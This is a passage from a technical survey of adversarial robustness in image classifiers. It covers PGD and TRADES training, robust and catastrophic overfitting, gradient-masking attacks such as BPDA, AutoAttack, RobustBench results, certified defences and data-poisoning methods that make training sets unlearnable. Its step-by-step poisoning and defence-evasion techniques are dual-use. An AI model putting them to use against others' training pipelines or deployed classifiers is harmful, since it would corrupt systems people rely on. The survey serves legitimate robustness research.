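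Balcan and colleagues tested alternating training on artificial data with one robust feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. It gave 100% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Minimising the exact worst-case loss directly, which is possible for a linear model, gave 70% for both.

The result applies less directly to the standard loop, in which the defender takes one small step on each perturbed batch before the attack runs again. Balcan and colleagues varied the number of weight updates per round while training linear classifiers to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. With one update, alternating training was about as robust as the direct method. A second update lowered robust accuracy by 10%, and a third by almost 20%. They found this surprising, but Danskin's theorem suggests that it happens because the gradient at the worst perturbation is correct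 for the first step, while later steps reuse an outdated perturbation. Reusing perturbations for several updates to save time therefore risks making the model less robust.

### The first results and the role of capacity

Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks in 2017 with the 8/255 budget and seven-step attack from the previous section. One was a standard residual network, and the other had layers ten times as wide. They compared PGD training with ordinary and FGSM training, and tested every model with 20 steps of PGD at the same budget.

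| Training method | Narrow, natural | Narrow, PGD | Wide, natural | Wide, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The wide network's robust accuracy of 45.8% was a large improvement on 3.5%, though Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory". Adversarial training also lowered natural accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Robust accuracy depends on how strong the attack is and what the attacker knows. It was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, the attack used in training, and 64.2% when the attacker computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network.

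MNIST was much easier. With ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained network reached 98.8% accuracy on natural images and 89.3% under the strongest attack. An ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

Capacity, roughly the complexity of the functions a network can represent, matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A robust classifier has to put the whole ball around each training image on the correct side of a boundary, not just the image itself, so the boundary may have to bend much more. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Under PGD training, the smallest networks predicted the same digit for every image, although they could learn to classify digits well with ordinary training.

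On CIFAR-10, network capacity had a much larger effect on training performance than on test performance. The average loss on perturbed training images was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one, equivalent to typical probabilities of 33% and 98% for the correct class. The wide network fit the perturbed training images almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 2.1 percentage points higher than the narrow network's. Most of its remaining failure was in generalising to new images.

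### TRADES and robust overfitting

PGD training never shows the model a clean image, which may contribute to the loss of natural accuracy. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( F(x; θ) ‖ F(x + δ; θ) ) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. This term does not use the label and penalises any change in the prediction under perturbation, even if the original prediction was wrong. A larger β gives more weight to stability and less to natural accuracy. The inner attack is still PGD, but it maximises the divergence instead of the loss. It has to start slightly away from x, because the divergence is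 at its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which researchers took as a substantial advance. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that its advantage over plain PGD training came largely from when training stopped. They trained a network with plain PGD and tracked its robust accuracy on test images under ten-step PGD. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. When they trained TRADES to convergence, its robust accuracy also declined, from 55.9% to 49.4%.

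Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. A model overfits when it fits its training examples ever more closely while getting worse on new ones. Overfitting does surprisingly little harm in ordinary deep learning, so practitioners commonly train for as long as possible, but Rice and colleagues found it in adversarial training on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
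|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to find the peak. The comparison with TRADES is still fair, since the published TRADES result also came from the checkpoint that did best on the test set. An unbiased estimate requires choosing the stopping point with separate validation images.

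Rice and colleagues looked for a better remedy than early stopping. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the decline but didn't prevent it, and it lowered the peak. Larger networks overfitted too. Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, did no better than early stopping. Only training with additional unlabelled images did better, reaching a higher peak, but its results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

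*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes the decline to non-robust features that the network memorises after the learning rate drops. Balcan and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which the trainer keeps fitting non-robust features in the perturbed data. Later methods still build on TRADES. For example, *MemLoss* (2025) adds a loss term for adversarial examples saved from previous epochs.

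### Counting and cutting the cost

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the slopes. Ordinary training does this once per batch. PGD training does it k more times for the attack, so an update takes about k + 1 times as much computation. For k = 7, the predicted factor is 8. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training of a wide CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, a factor of about 7. Earlier groups had used 53 and 128 high-end graphics processors to apply adversarial training to ImageNet.

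"Free" adversarial training removes most of this cost. One backward pass can produce the gradient with respect to the weights and the gradient with respect to the image together, and the standard loop uses only one of them each time. Shafahi and colleagues use both:

1. Compute both gradients on the current perturbed batch.
2. Update the weights with the first gradient, and move the perturbations by a full FGSM step of ε with the second.
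3. Clip the perturbations to the budget and repeat on the same batch, m times in all.
4. Move to the next batch, starting from the perturbations left over from the last one.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" divides the number of epochs by m, the number of times each batch is repeated in a row, to keep the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes and gave 85.96% natural accuracy and 46.82% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for seven-step PGD training. Each perturbation is one weight update out of date, but this did little harm at m = 8. Larger values of m reduce natural accuracy because the network sees the same batch too many times in a row.

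Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, which researchers had dismissed after results such as the 0.0% in the table above. They suspected that free training worked because each attack started away from the original image, so they started FGSM at a random point in the ball and took one step of 1.25ε, or 10/255 on CIFAR-10. Each update takes two pairs of passes, regardless of the attack's strength at test time. A network trained this way reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 83 hours for the original PGD code on the same hardware.

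Most of that saving came from two general techniques, and only a small part came from the one-step attack. The techniques are lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cuts the number of epochs. With both, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and free training in 17.4. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52, and both reached about 43% robust accuracy.

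Wong and colleagues' own figures show a gap between their one-step method and PGD training, although they describe their method as just as effective. PGD training, with the same speed-ups but longer runs, reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. On MNIST the two were almost equal, with the exact verifier from the previous section certifying 96.8% of test images at ε = 0.1 for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. The one-step method's robustness was therefore not a result of misleading gradients, at least for small networks at this ε.

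### Catastrophic overfitting

During one-step training, a reasonably robust network can lose all its resistance to PGD within a couple of epochs while its accuracy on FGSM images climbs. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and small changes to the attack can trigger it. In their CIFAR-10 runs with a budget of 8/255, they varied only the starting point and the step size.

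| Starting point | Step size | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The collapse does not show in natural accuracy, where the two collapsed networks score about as well as the others. Robust overfitting is a different failure that develops over many epochs and affects only new images, while the network continues to improve on perturbed training images. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy drops to zero on the training images as well.

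Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the perturbations. FGSM from the original image moves each pixel by the full ε or not at all, and a step of 2ε from a random start pushes every pixel to the edge of its range. The network can then learn to resist only those extreme values. In support of this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to find perturbations between the original image and the edge of the ball, a region FGSM does not search.

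The trainer can detect the collapse with little compute by running five steps of PGD on a single training batch after each epoch, and stop if accuracy suddenly drops. This rescued the network trained with FGSM from the original image, but it reached only 71.14% natural and 38.86% robust accuracy because training had to end early.

### The comparison with backdoors

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that a collapsed network behaves like one with a backdoor, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. When the perturbation is present, the network determines the class from it through a separate internal pathway, and it resists only FGSM attacks.

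They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, where one-step training is more likely to collapse. One network they trained with the random-start method of Wong and colleagues had 80.80% accuracy on clean images, 76.62% on FGSM images and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. A backdoored model likewise does well on clean inputs and responds reliably to its trigger.

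Zhao and colleagues tested for a trigger by keeping a running average of the perturbations for each class and adding a penalty to the training loss that discouraged perturbations from resembling their class average. The network no longer collapsed, and it reached 73.34% natural accuracy and 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD. They take this as confirmation that the perturbations contain a pattern specific to each class.

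This is better evidence than a resemblance between accuracy figures, because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. But it doesn't single out the backdoor explanation, since penalties that don't target class patterns also prevent the collapse. Zhao and colleagues also compared the distributions of perturbations for different classes, and found them distinct in a stable network but completely overlapping in a collapsed one. This fits the backdoor explanation less well, because if each class had a strong trigger of its own, the distributions should be easier to tell apart after the collapse. They conclude that the trigger is only a weak component of the perturbation.

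They also tried remedies from backdoor research. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch usually restored its ability to learn robustly, though they warn that the collapse tends to return. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalising these outliers was a more lasting remedy. It kept training stable in all three runs, with a final accuracy of 36.21% under ten-step PGD. Accuracy was 15.70% under a stronger suite of attacks, so the network still has little robustness at this budget even when it avoids the collapse.

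If the two problems share a mechanism, the outlier penalty should also help against poisoned data. Zhao and colleagues tested this, using ordinary rather than adversarial training, on an availability poison that adds one fixed pattern per class to the training images. When the poisoner's budget was 4/255, the penalty raised natural accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.57%, compared with 86.32% with adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can link a strong pattern directly to a label without the unusual weights that the penalty targets.

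Catastrophic overfitting therefore resembles availability poisoning more than a planted backdoor, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as a weak-trigger version of such poisoning. In a planted backdoor, an attacker chooses a pattern to force a wrong label, whereas in catastrophic overfitting the training procedure generates the perturbations from the network's own gradients, and they lead the network to the correct label. The experiments also concern one-step training. The one-step network gave much more uniform predictions on the perturbed images of each class than a PGD-trained network did, and Zhao and colleagues attribute catastrophic overfitting to the narrow range of directions that a single step can take.

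## Why PGD adversarial training became the standard baseline

Researchers still use PGD adversarial training as the baseline that a new defence has to beat, even though it is slow and lowers natural accuracy. It became the baseline because its robust accuracy barely fell under later attacks, while many rival defences lost most of theirs. Like many other defences, it also had an exact threat model and public code and trained models. The attacker knows the weights and can move the input anywhere in an ℓ∞ ball of stated size, and the release by Mądry and colleagues let other groups attack the same networks.

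Papers from 2026 still use PGD adversarial training as a standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99% over adversarial training alone for a small CIFAR-10 network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four ImageNet models trained with three-step PGD at 4/255 as its robust classifiers.

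### The 2018 test of nine defences

A defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested recent defences against that standard by attacking nine from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attackers, who know the weights and the defence. The study left out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one presented as robust only to black-box attackers, who can't see inside the model. Each attack stayed within the budget set in the defence's own paper.

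Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking, which means the model has no gradient that is useful to an attacker. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples even though they exist within the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of gradient masking and wrote an attack for each.

Some defences passed the image through a step with no useful derivative. Rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels would have this effect, because a small change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, which makes the gradient zero. The step's output is close to its input, so the attackers ran it normally in the forward pass and treated it as doing nothing in the backward pass. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Its gradients are slightly wrong, but over many iterations they still lead to an adversarial example.

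Other defences changed the image or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw could be wrong for the next, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many draws. The remaining defences ran the image through a long optimisation loop before classifying it, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The attackers wrote the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that the loop leaves h(z) unchanged, and searched over z.

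Six of the seven defences with masked gradients fell to an accuracy of 9% or less. The other, a defence for MNIST, kept 55%, although Athalye and colleagues showed that the principle behind it gives no protection in theory. Both defences without masked gradients were forms of adversarial training. One trained partly on adversarial examples computed in advance on another network and kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% at 0.031, about twice that budget.

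PGD training survived because it doesn't depend on blocking the attacker's search. Gradient attacks work normally on the network and succeed on about half the images, which is what Mądry and colleagues had reported. They had also run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for detecting masked gradients. Any of the following results is a warning sign:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
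- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. It could replace the image entirely, so it should always succeed.
- Random sampling in the ball finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues showed the second sign under ℓ2 attacks, as described earlier, but their robustness claim was for ℓ∞ perturbations, and it held.

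### AutoAttack

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for avoiding such mistakes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises its advice as using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds and verifying that each has converged. But in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist overestimated robustness. They blamed attacks that needed tuning by hand for every new defence, and built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings.

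Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and restarts from the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path.

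The first version maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the second uses a new loss because cross-entropy can hide gradients. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct class and 8 and 2 for two others. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged, but the probability of the correct class becomes 1 to within about 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to that gap, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

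DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25, with or without the factor of 100. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards a particular wrong class, and tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong prediction. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

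Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. They found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The table gives the accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models under each attack, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
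|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

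On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, and the black-box attack is weaker, as expected. On the other networks, the results vary widely between attacks. The level-sets network has an accuracy of 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under the DLR attack, because its logits are so large that the cross-entropy gradient is almost entirely zero. On the k-winners-take-all network, the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy more than all three white-box attacks, which is one of the warning signs from 2018.

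The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST model fell even less, from 89.62% to 88.50%. Seven CIFAR-10 models with higher reported robust accuracy than their CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 turned out to be less robust. Feature scattering and bilateral training are themselves variants of adversarial training, so the label alone does not guarantee robustness. Still, the most robust CIFAR-10 models in the study were all trained with variations of the PGD method.

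### RobustBench and the current scores

Croce, Hein and others started RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in 2020 to separate real progress from overestimated robustness in a field with more than 3,000 papers. It tests every model on the same images, with the same perturbation budget and the same attack, AutoAttack, and most of the models are available to download. It excludes models that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop at test time, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust.

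Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, a defence can withstand it and still fail against an attack designed for that defence. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For example, MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations, appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, Auto-PGD combined with BPDA then reduced it to 73.10%, below the same model's score without the add-on. For models with ordinary adversarial training and no add-ons, attacks stronger than AutoAttack have lowered the listed score by at most 0.13 percentage points.

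For each dataset, the table lists the top leaderboard model and, below it, a model from outside the leaderboard that scored higher under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Robust accuracy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | Leaderboard's best, from 2024 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 74.97% | Published in 2025 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | Leaderboard's best, from 2023 |
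| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 44.07% | Published in 2025 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 62.12% | Leaderboard's best, from 2024 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g | 71.0% | Published in 2024 |

A WideResNet is a residual network with extra-wide layers. The two numbers in its name give its depth and how many times wider it is than the standard design. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) achieved the higher scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer (ViT), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A ViT splits an image into patches and learns which to relate to each other.

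The ImageNet leader at 62.12% comes from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. That score may be too high, since it includes the MeanSparse add-on, whose benefit disappeared under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. The ViT-g comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). ImageNet scores have risen quickly. The only model at this budget in Croce and Hein's 2020 study scored 27.6%, and *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record 38.61%.

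### Where the gains came from

Most of the gains came from training on more images. RobustBench lists four versions of WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 that show this.

| Training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 57.14% |
| With extra real images | 2020 | 65.87% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 66.10% |
| With 50 million better generated images | 2023 | 70.69% |

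The first two models come from the same paper, so the difference of 8.73 percentage points is a fairly clean measure of what the extra images add. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, generated these images. They allow training on far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which helps reduce the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated training images within a single setup. A mid-sized vision transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 had 77.16% natural accuracy and 56.85% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images were generated, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. Training only on generated images worked almost as well.

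Larger networks also help. With the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy on RobustBench rises from 58.50% for a small 18-layer network to 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. Weight averaging gives a smaller gain. The trainer keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final model. After each update, the new average might be, for example, 99.5% of the old average plus 0.5% of the current weights. On the leaderboard, an entry with weight averaging scores 0.98 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar entry without it.

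For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training with one-step attacks on images at half the usual width and height, then finished with a short period of three-step PGD on full-size images. In a test on a smaller model, shrinking the images this way cut the computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small changes in architecture also matter, especially using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches.

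### How much further scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes and fitted formulas that predict the loss. With perfect generated images, their main formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the runs. Adding parameters shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images, and it is larger when the generated images are of lower quality.

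The fitted formulas indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same amount of training computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger one. With more computation, they reached 73.71%, the highest result in the RobustBench table.

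The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. This estimate extrapolates very far, since the study's best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, and it applies only to WideResNets trained with current methods. However, the results of Wu and colleagues are also consistent with robust accuracy growing slowly. Going from a mid-sized transformer trained for 2,000 epochs to a large one trained for 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97% and took about 16 times as much computation, based on their reported training speeds.

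Bartoldson and colleagues also investigated why robust accuracy should have a limit. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming people would also correctly classify every image the network did, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbed picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Some were ambiguous, and others looked like a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human estimate is 96.46%.

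The min-max objective assumes that no perturbation in the budget changes the correct label. At 8/255 on small images, that assumption fails often enough to distort the benchmark, and a model could get a perfect score only by agreeing with labels that people reject. The figure for human performance is a rough estimate because it comes from three raters, all from the research team. It also overstates how well people do, because the attack targeted the network rather than the raters.

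### The cost in natural accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images, but papers rarely report how many more. Bunzel compared the 186 models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same architecture or, in about half the cases, a similar one because no figure existed for the exact architecture. The average gap in natural accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The gap was 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 at the milder ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 and the others change by at most half a point.

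Researchers disagree about whether this loss of natural accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is, in a theoretical analysis that Bunzel cites. On the artificial data of Balcan and colleagues, described earlier, for example, a classifier has to ignore the non-robust features to resist the attacker, which lowers its natural accuracy from 100% to 70% whatever the training method.

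Photographs may not be like this, since people recognise most of them with or without the perturbation. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that accuracy and robustness can be reconciled, and the experiments of Wu and colleagues partly support this. Adding generated images raised both natural and robust accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Reducing the weight on stability in the TRADES loss from 6 to 3 also raised natural accuracy from 93.07% to 94.35% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.31%. Much of the early loss of natural accuracy therefore came from too little data and poorly chosen settings. Some of the loss remains, as the best model of Wu and colleagues has a natural accuracy of 95.76%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

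### Other perturbations and the missing guarantee

Adversarial training protects mainly against the perturbations it trains on. Athalye and colleagues warned in 2018 that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited robustness under other measures of size. *MultiRobustBench* later tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that robustness was below random guessing when the benchmark scored each model by its worst result.

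Larger training runs improve the transfer to other norms. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet model only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but it beat the previous best ℓ∞-trained models by 14.2 percentage points under ℓ2 attacks and 12.9 under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes. Some of the robustness is therefore general, but it doesn't extend to every kind of change. A defender who expects several kinds can train on all of them at once, though this takes more computation.

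There is also no proof behind the scores. An attack can only show that a model is at most so robust, and a better one could always lower the figure. Certified defences instead prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the prediction. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established for ℓ2 budgets in 2019, does this by classifying many copies of an image with random noise added and taking the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins on a share p of the copies, with p above one half, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

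R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. In practice p is a lower bound estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

This is a weak guarantee for ℓ∞ attacks. A perturbation of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, three times that radius. Certifying it with σ = 0.25 would require the classifier to give the same label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies, a rate too high to verify by sampling. With σ = 1, the same label on 96% of copies would be enough, but the noise would have a standard deviation equal to the full brightness range and would obscure the image.

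Other certified methods design or train the network so that its outputs are easy to bound. The only such model on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 table has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven bound is nearly tight. However, its natural accuracy is 44.73%, about half that of the original PGD-trained network. The difference is less extreme at smaller budgets. *LipShiFT* (2025) lists a certifiable CIFAR-10 network with 78.5% natural accuracy and 71.3% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (0.14). The adversarially trained transformer of Wu and colleagues has 97.00% and 86.06% on the same measures at a budget of 0.5, but without a guarantee.

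The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study used certified training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, with a proven minimum of 93.32%, compared with 88.50% for the PGD-trained model. But a certificate only guarantees that a trained classifier's prediction stays the same under bounded changes to the input, so a model trained on poisoned data can have a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

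## Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy

Adversarial training is most likely to help against availability poisoning, because the poisoner can usually change each training image by at most ε, the same kind of limit a test-time attacker faces, and the labels stay correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, point out that the poisoner often owns the data, so the "attacker" may be someone protecting their own photographs and the "defender" a company that scraped them.

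### Three ways to spoil a training set

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise. Their objective is the one for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum:

min over θ of E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The noise makes each image as easy as possible for the network to classify. To produce it for CIFAR-10, they alternated between training a network and adjusting the noise:

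1. Update the network's weights ten times on images that carry the current noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run 20 steps of PGD on every training image, moving each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss and clipping the noise to the budget.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy training images.

With a noise budget of 8/255, a new ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) trained on the poisoned images reached 19.93% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.77% when trained without the noise. The noise also worked on architectures other than the one used to generate it. For example, the accuracy of DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, fell from 95.04% to 20.25%. Huang and colleagues explain that the loss on the poisoned images is already close to zero, so the network behaves as if there were nothing to learn from them.

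Fowl and colleagues made adversarial poisons by raising the loss instead of lowering it. They perturbed each image until a fixed network assigned it to another class, and kept the original label. Huang and colleagues had tried a 20-step version and reported that it did not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps, included random crops and flips in the optimisation, and produced the strongest poison of its time.

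On ImageNet, poisoning lowered accuracy more when it pushed every image of a class towards the same wrong class than when it simply raised the loss. A ResNet-18 reached 66.56% accuracy when trained on clean data, 36.63% with the loss-raising attack, and 1.45% with the class-targeted attack. Even with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the class-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 3.57%. One suggested explanation is that the loss-raising attack moves most images into a small number of classes, so its perturbations carry little information about the label and the network can ignore them.

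The third method needs no network. The poisoner draws one random pattern for each class and adds it to every image in that class. Random noise drawn separately for each image is nearly harmless, but a pattern that always appears with the same label predicts that label perfectly. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, generated such a poison for CIFAR-10 in about six seconds, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.12%, about the level of random guessing. An earlier attack they tested took five days to prepare and did less damage. However, Huang and colleagues found that the network learns real content for about 15 epochs before it switches to the random patterns, so a trainer who stops early escapes most of the harm. Error-minimising noise, by contrast, worked throughout training.

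All three methods add something to the training images that predicts the label there but not in ordinary photographs. Many researchers describe it as a shortcut that even a linear classifier could use. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this account is incomplete, because some effective poisons are no easier to separate with a linear classifier than clean images are, and simple networks suffer least. On adversarial poisons, a two-layer network reached 55.78% accuracy, almost the same as its 56.15% on clean data, while a ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 11.21%.

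Zhu and colleagues propose that a poison works by reducing the mutual information between the features a network extracts from clean images and those it extracts from poisoned ones. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Across ten kinds of noise, the reduction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. This is suggestive, but both are effects of the same training run and could correlate without one causing the other.

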